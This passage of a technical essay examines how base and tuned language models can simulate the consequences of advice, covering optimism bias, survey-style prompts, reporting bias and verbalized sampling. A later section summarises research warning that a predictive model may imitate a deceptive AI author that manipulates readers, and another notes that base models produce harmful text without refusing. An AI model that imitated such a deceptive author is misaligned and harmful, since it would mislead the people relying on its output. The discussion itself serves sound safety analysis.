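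Of 16 tuned models from eight companies, 14 had positive average scores, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Scores hardly changed with temperature, and differences between models were nearly five times as large as differences between languages.

The score measures inconsistency, not error, because nobody knows how many such students would pass. A model could be consistent but badly wrong, or inconsistent but right on average. The score also can't show whether a model overrates good outcomes or bad ones, a problem Cho and Koshiyama don't mention. It equals P(good) + P(bad) − 100, so swapping the two probabilities leaves it unchanged. If GPT-5.4 had given the student a 20% chance of passing and a 72% chance of failing, the score would still be −8. A positive score means that the two probabilities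 add up to more than 100, which happens when a model overrates good outcomes, bad outcomes, or whichever outcome the question names.

Cho and Koshiyama published separate averages for the two questions for six models, from a smaller set of runs. These averages suggest that optimism is often not the cause. The last column is a new calculation that averages each model's direct estimate for a good outcome, P(good), with the estimate implied by its answer for a bad one, 100 − P(bad).

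| Model | P(good) | P(bad) | Score | Combined estimate of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

Haiku and Gemini Pro count as optimistic only because of their high probabilities for bad outcomes, since their probabilities for good outcomes average slightly below 50%. Their combined estimates are lower than that of Sonnet, which counts as pessimistic. So the result for 14 of 16 models is solid evidence that a question's wording distorts stated probabilities, but only weak evidence that models expect things to go well. A developer can therefore ask about both outcomes and average the answers, which gives a 76% chance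 of passing in the student's case.

### What tuning did to the score

Cho and Koshiyama also tested eleven matched pairs on the same scenarios.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
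| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Tuning moved every Llama model toward optimism, as the score defines it, and every Qwen model away from it, so tuning doesn't always have the same effect. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's developer rewarded helpfulness while Qwen's rewarded truthfulness, but they didn't test this. The families are also small. If each change were a coin toss, all five Qwen models would fall one time in 32, and all four Llama models would rise one time in 16.

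Base models are not neutral either. Only two, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored within two points of zero, and the rest ranged from −33.7 to +16.1. In two of the five Qwen pairs, the tuned model scored further from zero than its base model. Some of the base scores are also less reliable, because base models don't always answer in the requested format. The researchers could read only about 60% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models and 11% of those from the Mistral base model.

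The score is ambiguous here too. After tuning, the two probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B gives for a scenario add up to about 122 on average. The tuned model may expect happier endings, or it may have become more likely to agree with any outcome it is given. To tell which, we would need the average of each probability for both the base and tuned models.

### Supplying the base rate

The distortion disappeared on 15 control questions that Cho and Koshiyama included, where the probability was known or stated, such as a graduate program that admits 25% of applicants. All the models gave the correct figure for both outcomes, and the average score was exactly zero.

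This suggests a simple remedy. If a developer knows that one client in ten fails to pay for work without a contract, they can include that figure in the simulator's prompt. This is better than warning the model about optimism. When Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its average estimate fell by only 3.6 points, which they count as about a third of its optimistic bias.

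Much everyday advice has no known base rate. Where a rate is known, it describes a whole class of cases and may not fit the client in question, who may have an excellent record. GPT-4o could repeat stated proportions but not sample from them, so a stated rate is more likely to help a simulator that reports probabilities than one that writes a single story per call.

Other details in the prompt can easily outweigh good intentions. Adding one favorable sentence to a scenario, such as one saying that a startup had kept several customers for years, raised GPT-5.4's and Claude Sonnet's estimates by 13 to 15 points, and adding one unfavorable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. This supports Liang and colleagues' recommendation to keep the policy's sales talk out of the simulator's prompt.

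Correcting the bias in a model's probabilities may not correct it in the model's other answers. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model to rate how strongly it would recommend acting and not acting, instead of asking for probabilities. Six of the seven scores turned negative, ranging from −13 to −69. When they asked about the importance of opportunities and risks, all seven scores were positive. A developer who uses one model as both simulator and judge would have to check each role for bias separately.

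### Optimism without raters

A tilt toward good outcomes may come from raters who prefer good news, but training data can also produce it without them. The clearest case comes from robotics, where a world model is a program that takes an image of a scene and a command and generates a video of what the robot will do. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered commands so that the robot should fail in one of six ways, such as gripping too weakly, letting go too early or overshooting the object. They then used other AI models, checked against human annotations, to judge whether the generated video showed the failure.

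The 12 systems preserved between 12.8% and 87.2% of failures, and nine turned more than half of the failures into successes. Their videos showed the object reaching its destination even though the command should have made the robot drop it.

Yang and colleagues blame the training data. Robot demonstration datasets consist mostly of successes because the people who compile them tend to discard failed attempts. A model can then predict the ending quite well from the opening image alone and learn to make little use of the command. As expected, further training on such demonstrations raised the success rate of the smaller version of DreamDojo, an open system, from 14% to 92% on normal tasks and lowered its share of preserved failures from 48.7% to 23.1%.

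Part of that fall may come from the model becoming more competent, because a model that can hardly show a robot completing any task will also show failures when it should. The larger DreamDojo fits the pattern less well, since its share of preserved failures was 12.8% both before and after the extra training. No experiment in the study varied only the proportion of failures in the data, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

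The same thing could happen with text, since writers choose what to report. Company websites feature happy customers and complaint forums feature angry ones, so the kind of document a prompt imitates may determine whether a base model's outcomes skew positive or negative.

### From human choices to consequences

None of these experiments had a base model and its tuned version write accounts of what followed a piece of advice and then compared the endings with real ones. The records of surveys, games and psychology experiments are substitutes that resemble some consequences more closely than others. A client's decision whether to pay is shaped by earlier dealings, much like a decision in the later rounds of a bargaining game. But skill at predicting people may not help a model predict whether a laptop battery will last until the evening, since that isn't a human decision.

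Hu and colleagues found that models predicted stated opinions more accurately than choices in risky bets and moral dilemmas. Opinions are a less relevant substitute for consequences than choices are, because the consequences of advice depend mostly on what people do and what then happens to them.

The tilt results are also limited because Cho and Koshiyama asked models for probabilities, which may not match how often each outcome occurs in the stories those models write. GPT-4o's behavior with stated targets suggests that a model that gives the student a 76% chance of passing might write stories in which the student passes every time. The mismatch could be even larger for base models. They are trained to continue documents, so giving a percentage in a fixed format is an unnatural task for them, and a strange number reveals little about how their stories would end.

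## Asking a base model for consequences

In many matched comparisons, base models predict people's choices better than their tuned versions do, but a developer can't rely on one to answer when asked what happened to the student. It may well follow "Did the battery last?" with five more questions, as in a web form. Simulator framing avoids this by giving the model an unfinished report to complete.

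### Prompts as openings of documents

The best-known account of base models in these terms is *Simulators*, an essay by a writer known as Janus. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* dates it to September 2022, just before ChatGPT. Earlier writers on AI risk had debated whether advanced AI should be, for example, an agent that pursues goals or an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued that GPT-3 was none of these. It was trained to produce text that resembled its training data, true or not, so it would write a wrong answer when the likely author of the text would have been wrong.

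This changes how one writes a prompt. In an example from *Preface to simulacra and simulation*, GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like the output of a Python program than when it asked for a sorted list, because Python sorts more reliably than people do by hand. The preface adds that such tricks rarely produced much economic value, because it is hard to construct a document that would naturally continue with, for example, bug-free code for the feature one needs. Simulating consequences is less demanding, because the model only has to produce an ordinary outcome rather than an excellent piece of work.

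Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give a more formal version in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They compare the collection of training data to a camera. The model never has access to the world, only to text that people wrote and that scrapers and filters let through. A prompt acts as an *observation conditional*, which limits the model to worlds where this text would have appeared in the data, and the continuation is a guess at what would appear next. In one example, which is nearly a consequence simulator, the prompt describes a researcher starting a project, and the model writes an observation of the outcome a year later. To do this well, it has to estimate what happened during the year, which the prompt doesn't describe.

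A developer can condition the model only on the observation of a document that describes the student buying laptop C, not on the purchase itself. The model's prediction will therefore also reflect why such a document would exist and what sort of student would appear in it.

### A prompt for the laptop purchase

This invented prompt imitates a survey archive:

```
STUDENT LAPTOP PANEL: TWELVE-WEEK FOLLOW-UP
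Interviewers called every student who registered a purchase,
including those with nothing to report.

Record 112
Laptop: 13-inch, $910, listed weight 1.2 kg
Need: light enough to carry all day
Action: bought it on 27 September 2021
Need met after twelve weeks (yes/no): yes
Notes: Takes it everywhere. Finds the keyboard shallow and
still writes essays on the old desktop.
END OF RECORD

Record 113
Laptop: 16-inch, $1,080, listed memory 8 GB
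Need: video editing for a film course
Action: bought it on 2 October 2021
Need met after twelve weeks (yes/no): no
Notes: Short clips are fine. Anything over ten minutes
freezes, so she books a machine in the media lab.
END OF RECORD

Record 114
Laptop: 15-inch, $640, no battery life listed
Need: a full day of lectures without a charger
Action: bought it on 4 October 2021
Need met after twelve weeks (yes/no):
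```

The prompt stops after the last colon, and the model continues from there. One could build it in this order:

1. Choose a document that reports outcomes. A product page might end with the specification, but a follow-up record has to say how things went.
2. State who is in the archive. People with nothing to report seldom write anything, so the heading says that the interviewers called them too.
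3. Date the record in the past. Hubinger and colleagues found that text-davinci-002, an early tuned model from OpenAI, often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they carried a date after 2022, even if it had accepted the same text with an earlier date. The pattern was erratic (one article could fail in 2050 and pass in 2100), but they weakly concluded that such models treat text about the future as fiction.
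4. Enter the known facts and the user's needs. If the developer has a measured battery life for laptop C, it belongs here.
5. Describe the action in neutral words.
6. Put a few complete records in front. They show the model the format, but they also suggest proportions, and one "yes" and one "no" may make a dead battery look like an even bet. It would be better to draw a different handful for each call from a large pool of real records. Simulated records should stay out of the pool, or the simulator's errors will feed on themselves.
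7. End every record with the same marker, so that a program knows when to stop. Without one, the model will probably go on to invent Record 115.

The prompt leaves out the policy's promise that the battery will "easily last the day", so the policy can't use it to influence its own evaluation. With a base model, it's also hard to predict which way the promise would push the outcome, because a promise in a brochure comes before a satisfied customer, while "the shop told me it would last all day" in a review reads like the start of a complaint. The effect could be large, since a single added sentence shifted tuned models' estimates in Cho and Koshiyama's tests.

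The record should include what the student did because of the policy's advice, but omit the policy's claims. For example, if the policy told the student to leave the charger at home, the record should include that the student attended lectures without a charger. A fixed template is safer than a free summary, since a model that has just read a sales pitch may carry over its tone.

### What the action reveals about the user

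Hubinger and colleagues give an example of how a model can draw the wrong conclusion from an action. If the prompt includes the fact that Evan Hubinger moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, while a model with the information that he grew up there might infer that there was an earthquake. Both models treat the action as evidence about the circumstances, which can distort a comparison between two pieces of advice.

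Suppose a freelancer asks whether to insist on a written contract. In this invented example, a contract halves the risk of non-payment with every client: from 20% to 10% with shady clients, and from 2% to 1% with reliable ones. But freelancers mostly insist on contracts when a client seems shady. If 80% of the accounts with a contract and 20% of those without one involve shady clients, the rates of non-payment in the text are

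- with a contract: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%
- without a contract: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

A base model that reproduced these proportions perfectly would make contracts look harmful, and the judge's feedback would train the policy to advise against them. Better prediction doesn't remove this error, because the model already predicts correctly what usually happens to freelancers who insist on contracts. The feedback should instead depend on what would happen if this particular freelancer insisted on one.

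The developer can fix this by putting whatever drives the choice into the prompt. Once the record describes the client, the comparison is between 10% and 20%, or between 1% and 2%, and using the contract looks better in both cases. When the developer doesn't know what drives the choice, the record could say that the freelancer was following a general checklist. That gives the model an explanation for the contract other than a suspicious client, although it's unclear how much weight a base model would give it.

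### Sampling accounts and reading probabilities

To get outcomes from this prompt, the developer can have the model write many complete records and count how they end. Alternatively, the program can stop at "(yes/no):" and read the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word.

Reading the model's probability for a category directly takes much less compute than estimating it from samples. A single reading gives the probability with no sampling noise. With 100 sampled records, an estimate of 30% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and a developer would need about 300 records for a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a 1% outcome. When the category comes before the notes, as it does here, samples at temperature 1 only estimate the same probability, so they add no information about it.

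Shapira and colleagues read their game predictions this way. They ended each prompt with the beginning of a data field so that the next word would be a decision, then divided the probability of "accept" by the total probability of all the allowed decisions. Because this division hides any probability the model gave to other words, they required valid answers to have at least 80% of the probability.

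Even when the two answers together get 80% of the probability, the estimate for a rare outcome can be badly wrong. Suppose a model gives "paid" 77.6%, "unpaid" 2.4% and other words 20%. Dividing 2.4% by 80% gives non-payment a probability of 3%, just under the 3.8% at which the freelancer's risky job stops looking like the better choice. But the other 20% might have gone to phrases such as "still waiting" or "partly". Depending on how those accounts would end, the model's real estimate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 22.4%.

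The prompt's format matters a great deal. When Shapira and colleagues also tried prompts in natural language and in a simplified layout, the base models put so little probability on the allowed words that the results were unusable. Ten other wordings, all with structured formatting, worked.

A reading also covers only the categories the developer thought of. If laptop C's hinge tends to break in November, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" won't show it, but a few of the sampled notes might. A judge may also need an account to react to, since "no: 30%" doesn't convey what an afternoon with a dead laptop is like.

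The two methods work well together. The program reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no", then fills in each answer in turn and has the model write the notes. The judge rates both accounts, and the program weights the ratings by 0.7 and 0.3. This takes two accounts instead of dozens, and the dead battery is always included. The approach requires numerical ratings that reflect the size of each loss. It also makes the simulator easy to correct, because if the shop's warranty records show a rate of 20%, the developer can use that figure instead of the model's.

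### Drift, document types and unusable output

Small changes to a document's opening can change what a model writes next. Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution existed. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, naming an alignment research group, it wrote that the report presented a full solution. This was one sample per title, from a later tuned model rather than a base model, but the longer title changed the claim without making it more reliable. Similarly, a laptop record that opens like a complaint form would contain more dead batteries, whatever the laptop. A developer could write the same purchase as a survey record, a forum post and a repair log, and be suspicious of any outcome that appears in only one.

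A longer opening helps make clear what kind of document the model is continuing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) gave models the first 500 words of a human text to continue. Base models did this without instructions. Tuned models tended to treat the passage as a task, summarizing it, rating it or answering questions in it, until the researchers told them to continue it. But base models can fail. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, produced no viable text in Czech, and at temperature 0 some models repeated a single Czech sentence or paragraph indefinitely.

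For short answers in a fixed format, the failure rate depends heavily on the model. Cho and Koshiyama got readable answers about 60% of the time from two Llama base models and 11% of the time from one Mistral base model, but at least 91% of the time from each of the other eight base models. At 60%, a developer needs about 1.7 calls for each readable answer, and at 11% about nine. A base model completing a record might do better than one asked for a percentage, though nobody seems to have measured this.

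Discarding unusable accounts can skew the spread of outcomes, which is a bigger problem than the wasted calls. If bad outcomes take longer to describe, more of those accounts will hit the length limit and be discarded. For example, suppose the true split is 70% good outcomes and 30% dead batteries, and the program can use 66% of the good accounts and 46% of the bad ones. Overall, 60% of the accounts are usable, but dead batteries make up only 23% of those, rather than 30%. Cho and Koshiyama rightly checked for this, and report that the Llama failures were unrelated to whether the question was about a good or a bad outcome. Recording the category before the notes avoids most of the problem, because a record that breaks off halfway still counts.

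### What happens and what people write about

A perfect base model would reproduce how often outcomes appear in text. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme questioned the assumption that this matches how often they happen. People leave out what everybody knows and write about what is unusual. As a result, the words "people murder" are more common in text than "people breathe", an example cited in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026). Similarly, *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news text mentions plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

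News coverage offers the clearest measurements because independent records of the events exist. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compares German news reports of landslides with two databases. The Global North accounted for 46% of the landslides in the news, but 14% and 24% of those in the databases. Factors other than distance also affect coverage. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites a 2007 finding that a disaster in Africa needed 40 times the death toll of one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American media.

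Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) collected more than 280 million online reviews from 25 platforms and found that most reviews on most platforms were very positive or very negative. They also used surveys and experiments to confirm that an important reason is self-selection, since customers with extreme opinions are more likely to write a review. Suppose that 30% of buyers return a laptop, 40% keep it with a lasting annoyance and 30% are delighted, and that buyers at either extreme are three times as likely to write a review as those in the middle. The reviews will then split 41/18/41. The average is unchanged, but the spread is too wide, which is the opposite of mode collapse.

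The average also shifts when people with bad outcomes are more likely to write about them. Suppose 2% of clients fail to pay, which leaves the freelancer's job without a contract better on average than the safe one. If unpaid freelancers are five times as likely to post about it, non-payment makes up 9.3% of the accounts. The simulated average then falls from 0.58 to −0.94, and the judge rates the safe job higher. A base model could therefore make the policy too cautious about the same rare losses that a tuned model leaves out.

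Evidence on whether larger models can learn to correct for this is mixed and comes from other tasks. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that small models exaggerate the bias in text. When Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical color of objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, very large ones such as PaLM and GPT-3 overcame some forms of it. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* takes the opposite view for models that combine images and text. Colors are also an easy case because some text does mention that grass is green, whereas hardly any gives the share of freelancers who were paid without incident last year. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that models may predict unlikely events as often as likely ones because unlikely events are overrepresented in text.

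If the developer knows how much more likely one outcome is to get written up than the others, they can correct for this by dividing its odds by that factor. In the freelancer's case, dividing the odds by five brings 9.3% back to 2%. Usually nobody knows the factor, so it is safer to imitate documents whose authors didn't choose what to report, such as warranty logs, court registers and surveys that follow everyone. The choice of document should make a difference, because Schoenmueller and colleagues found that reviews were less polarized on some platforms than on others, depending on how selective customers were about what they reviewed.

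The sentence about interviewers in the laptop prompt is an attempt at this. It is unclear whether it works, because complete surveys are rare in web text and a base model may fall back on the proportions it learned from reviews. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a paper on how more news can make model forecasts less accurate, includes a similar warning in one of its prompts, which tells the forecasting model that news coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. The risk that a model will treat coverage as evidence is also a reason not to paste news articles into a simulator's prompt as background.

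### Harmful text without refusals

A tuned model often declines to write about self-harm, drug doses or violence, whereas a base model has had no training to refuse. In a forum comment, janus recommended code-davinci-002, the base model of GPT-3.5, to anyone who wanted "uncensored" output, but warned that it needed more careful prompting and selection. If the policy has given someone dangerous medical advice, an accurate account of the consequences may be hard to read, and a base model might add usable instructions or abuse that nobody asked for. It may also repeat passages from its training data, which could include real people's names.

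Refusals would be a serious fault in a simulator because they would be most common for the most dangerous advice. The judge would then see no consequences in the cases where consequences matter most. A softened account would be little better, because it would make the advice look safer than it is.

Much of the risk depends on where the text goes. If the program only reads category probabilities, the base model writes no accounts. If an AI judge rates the accounts, no person has to read them, and the developer can delete them afterward. The policy learns from the ratings and doesn't need to train on the accounts. If people judge the accounts, a tuned model can remove graphic detail first, as long as it keeps the bad outcomes. A filter that discards every account of an overdose would restore the tilt that the base model was supposed to avoid.

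### Imitating fiction

Base models learn from novels as well as from surveys, and in novels overconfident characters fail and kind ones are rewarded more often than in real life. A simulator that reproduced this pattern would predict bad outcomes for bold advice and good outcomes for cautious advice regardless of the facts, and its accounts would be vivid enough to persuade a judge.

Hubinger and colleagues consider the confusion of fiction with fact a minor problem. They suggest adding observations that are improbable in fiction, such as reports from several independent sources. They also propose training models on text labeled with its true date and web address, so that a prompt could specify a reliable site. Only someone who trains a base model can do that, but anyone can add dull details to the document that are unusual in short stories, such as record numbers, prices and an interviewer's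 flat notes.

The details in a prompt also have to be consistent. If one is impossible, the model may treat the whole scene as invented. If one is very unlikely, the most probable explanation may be that the text is a prompt for a language model, and the model may then write more of the prompt instead of an outcome. A developer can catch this second failure by checking whether the output contains an outcome.

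### Predicting text by other AI systems

Hubinger and colleagues warn most strongly that a model may predict what an AI author would write. They had text-davinci-002 write an article on the future of AI, and the sample ended by stating that an AI had written it. The model had been instruction-tuned, which may have encouraged that answer, but the warning doesn't depend on this example. As AI systems write more of the internet, a good predictor will attribute more text to them, especially text of unusual quality. A brilliant game of chess, for example, almost certainly came from people in 1990 but from a machine by 2022.

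In their worst case, someone asks a powerful model for a complete solution to the alignment problem. People are unlikely to produce one soon, so the model may assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI author trying to manipulate readers than to a human one. It would then imitate that AI as well as it could. The danger grows as the requested text becomes less likely to have a human author. One safeguard they discuss is to request only what people would plausibly produce.

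An interview about a laptop battery easily meets that condition, so the catastrophic version is a remote concern for everyday advice. It would be less remote for a simulator that had to describe the world ten years after a government followed the policy's advice on AI. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that risk can add up over many separate runs even when each is very safe. Training on 11,000 comparisons, with two pieces of advice per comparison and 20 accounts per piece, would take 440,000 calls. If each call independently had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure would be about 36%. A single bad account among 440,000 would hardly affect the policy's training, but a text that manipulated its reader could do other kinds of harm.

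A more mundane version of the problem is more likely. Chatbots write product reviews, and those reviews probably resemble the output of any other collapsed simulator. If a fifth of the relevant text came from chatbots and always described a happy ending, a base model that matched the mixture would lower the probability of the dead battery from 30% to 24% and of the unpaid invoice from 10% to 8%. The freelancer's ranking would not change until about 62% of the text came from chatbots. But a base model won't necessarily match the mixture on every prompt. If part of the prompt reads as if a chatbot wrote it, the model may continue as a chatbot would, with outcomes as collapsed as a chatbot's.

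This is another reason to use human-written records as examples and to give them dates before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Short continuations also help, since a long one consists mostly of the model's own text. According to janus, GPT-3 sometimes inferred that it was GPT-2 when its output began to loop. The article on the future of AI also suggests a test, in which the developer appends "These notes were written by" to a generated record and checks how much probability the model assigns to an AI author.

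### Which base models are available

Developers who train their own assistants already have the base models they started from. Everyone else depends on the base models that companies publish. The largest families of matched pairs in Shapira and colleagues' 2026 study were Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google), Falcon (the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi), Llama (Meta), OLMo (the Allen Institute for AI), DeepSeek and SmolLM (Hugging Face). Cho and Koshiyama also used a base model from Mistral, but they tested GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini only in tuned form. Someone outside those companies who wants a realistic spread of outcomes may therefore have to use a simulator with less knowledge than the policy it helps to train.

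A published base model may also have been trained on other models' output. Milička and colleagues write that this can't be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. They therefore singled out davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, and compared it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which physicists value because it contains no fallout. Because davinci-002 is older, it can't know about laptops, laws or medicines that appeared after its training data ended.

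Milička and colleagues don't rule out that these models learned from artificial text, but they don't estimate how much. Scrapers can collect chatbot text from the web by accident, and developers may add synthetic text or sample conversations on purpose to make later tuning easier. The deliberate additions matter more for a simulator because they teach the model to respond as an assistant before official tuning begins. OLMo's developers publish its training data, so anyone can check it. For most other model families, the practical course is to test the base model on questions whose answers have known proportions, and to treat "base" as a description of the model's stage in the developer's process.

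## Prompting experiments that ask a tuned model for outcomes with probabilities

A developer who has no suitable base model can keep the tuned model and change the request. The program asks for several things that could have happened to the freelancer, with a probability for each, instead of asking what happened. Zhang and colleagues released this method, called verbalized sampling, in October 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. It requires no training and no access to the model's internal probabilities, so it works with commercial chat models. Their experiments covered poems, jokes, lists of facts and simulated charity donors, but not the consequences of advice.

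### The prompt and its variants

The standard prompt instructs the model to write five responses to each query and give each one a numerical probability. It also specifies whether to sample from the full distribution or from the tails, where each response's probability is below 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two extensions. In VS-CoT, the model reasons step by step before it writes the list. In VS-Multi, the program asks for five more responses at each turn of one conversation. They compared the original method and both extensions with requests for a single response per call and with requests for a plain list without probabilities, keeping the total number of responses equal. The comparison with the plain list matters most for judging the method, because it shows the effect of asking for probabilities.

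### One item, a list and a distribution

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model collapses to something different for each kind of request. If the collapse is complete, the model has exactly one reply to any given prompt.

- If the prompt asks what happened, the reply is one account, the most typical one. Every call gives the same account.
- If the prompt asks for five different accounts, the reply is always the same list. A program that picks from it at random gives each account a probability of 20%.
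- If the prompt asks for five accounts with probabilities, the list is again always the same, but the program can pick according to the stated numbers. A 90/10 split is now possible.

In the last two cases the program supplies the randomness, so it no longer matters that the model can't.

The assumption of complete collapse is crude but harmless. The proof that asking for a distribution can recover the base model's spread has a more serious gap. It assumes that the stated probabilities equal the base model's and that the list can include every possible response. It then shows that sampling from the list reproduces the base model's distribution, and that if each stated probability is off by at most ε, so is each resulting probability. This proves that a list can express the base model's distribution, but only experiments can show whether a tuned model will write that list. If a list of five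 responses leaves out an outcome with a 10% probability, ε is already at least 0.10.

The claim that a plain list gives at best a uniform distribution also depends on the items being distinct. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list 20 draws, with repeats allowed, the list matched uneven target distributions about as well as stated probabilities did.

Even a perfect result would reproduce the base model's distribution, including its bias toward the outcomes that people write about.

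### Simulated donors

The experiment closest to consequence simulation uses PersuasionForGood, a 2019 collection of 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate part of their task payment to the charity Save the Children. Zhang and colleagues kept the 939 conversations with consistent donation records and set aside 200 of them for testing. GPT-4.1 played the persuader, and the model under test played the person being persuaded, using that participant's description, and either donated or didn't.

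At each turn, the tested model wrote several candidate replies with probabilities, and a program picked one to continue the conversation. In one version, the model set the number of candidates and the program picked among them with equal chances. In the other, the model always wrote five and the program picked according to the stated probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance to compare the simulated donations with those of real people. The KS distance is the largest gap, across all amounts, between the share of real people who gave at most that much and the share of simulated people who did. If half the real participants give nothing and 80% of the simulated ones do, the distance is at least 0.30.

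| KS distance from human donations | One reply | Plain list | Candidates, equal chances | Five candidates, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.373 | 0.308 | 0.211 | 0.243 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.368 | 0.238 | 0.114 | 0.178 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.259 | 0.157 | 0.172 | 0.205 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.319 | 0.277 | 0.190 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.562 | 0.508 | 0.303 | 0.329 |
| Average of all nine models | 0.423 | 0.323 | 0.213 | 0.268 |

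Verbalized sampling brought every model closer to the human donations than single replies did. This is encouraging for consequence simulation because the outcome emerged over a long exchange instead of being picked from a list of options. The transcripts also changed. One donor simulated with single replies pledged a dollar and then exchanged thanks with the persuader until the conversation ended, while one simulated with verbalized sampling was short of grocery money, offered ten cents and later withdrew the offer.

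As a benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on the conversations they hadn't set aside for testing, and it reached a KS distance of 0.119. They describe GPT-4.1 with verbalized sampling as matching it, but GPT-4.1's distance of 0.211 is clearly larger. DeepSeek-R1 did match it, at 0.114. If each simulated set contained 200 donations, like the test set, two samples from the same distribution would differ by more than about 0.136 at most one time in twenty, so this test couldn't distinguish either model's donations from the real distribution. Training a small model on a few hundred real records therefore worked about as well as the best prompting method.

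In this experiment, choosing candidates with equal chances worked better than choosing them by their stated probabilities, giving a smaller KS distance for all nine models. The two versions also used different numbers of candidates, so the weights may not be the cause. But if a model gives its highest probability to the polite, typical reply, weighting will bring back some of the collapse that asking for a list removed.

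Zhang and colleagues also measured the average difference between each simulated donation and the corresponding person's real donation. Averaged over the nine models, this fell only from 0.685 with single replies to 0.636 and 0.635 with verbalized sampling. We should expect little improvement, because a collapsed simulator can score better on this measure than a realistic one. Suppose 60% of people give nothing and 40% give a dollar. A simulator that always predicts $0 is off by $0.40 on average. One that predicts a dollar at random 40% of the time is off by $0.48, so a developer who chose by average error per person would pick the collapsed simulator.

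### Fifty states

Zhang and colleagues tested whether stated probabilities resemble those that a base model learns. They had Claude 4 Sonnet list US states with probabilities, averaged ten replies, and compared the result with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.12. When asked for one state at a time, the model kept returning a few, such as California and Texas.

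KL(P‖Q), the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, has no upper limit. For example, stating a 12% chance of a dead laptop battery when the right figure is 30% gives a divergence of about 0.12. That is a serious error when there are only two outcomes, but the same divergence over fifty states is a good result.

The order of P and Q also matters. Suppose the freelancer's client has a 10% chance of not paying and the model leaves that outcome out. KL(truth‖model) is then infinite, but KL(model‖truth) is only 0.105, lower than the figure for the states. Only a small KL(truth‖model), which averages over the true distribution, is reassuring about rare outcomes.

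The states are also an unusually easy case because everyone agrees on the complete list. The reference distribution counts mentions in text, so it doesn't measure how often anything happens.

In a broader test with 40 similar questions, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 answers per question in lists of 20 and counted how often each answer appeared, ignoring the stated probabilities. The average KL divergence from the text frequencies was 3.50, much worse than the earlier 0.12. Part of the reason must be that a list of distinct answers includes California and Vermont once each, regardless of how often each appears in text. Missing answers would also raise the divergence, and verbalized sampling produced only 67% of the known valid answers, though this was more than the 10% from single requests.

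### How much the probabilities add

Several experiments by Zhang and colleagues allow a comparison between a plain list and a list with probabilities. The last column of the table shows the standard version, without step-by-step reasoning or further turns.

| Measure | One response per call | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from text frequencies, 40 questions (lower is better) | 14.43 | 4.27 | 3.50 |
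| KL from a fair die (lower is better) | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| Variety of jokes, rated by people from 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Variety of poems, same scale | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Variety of stories, same scale | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Math accuracy after training on generated questions | 30.6% | 34.3% | 36.1% |

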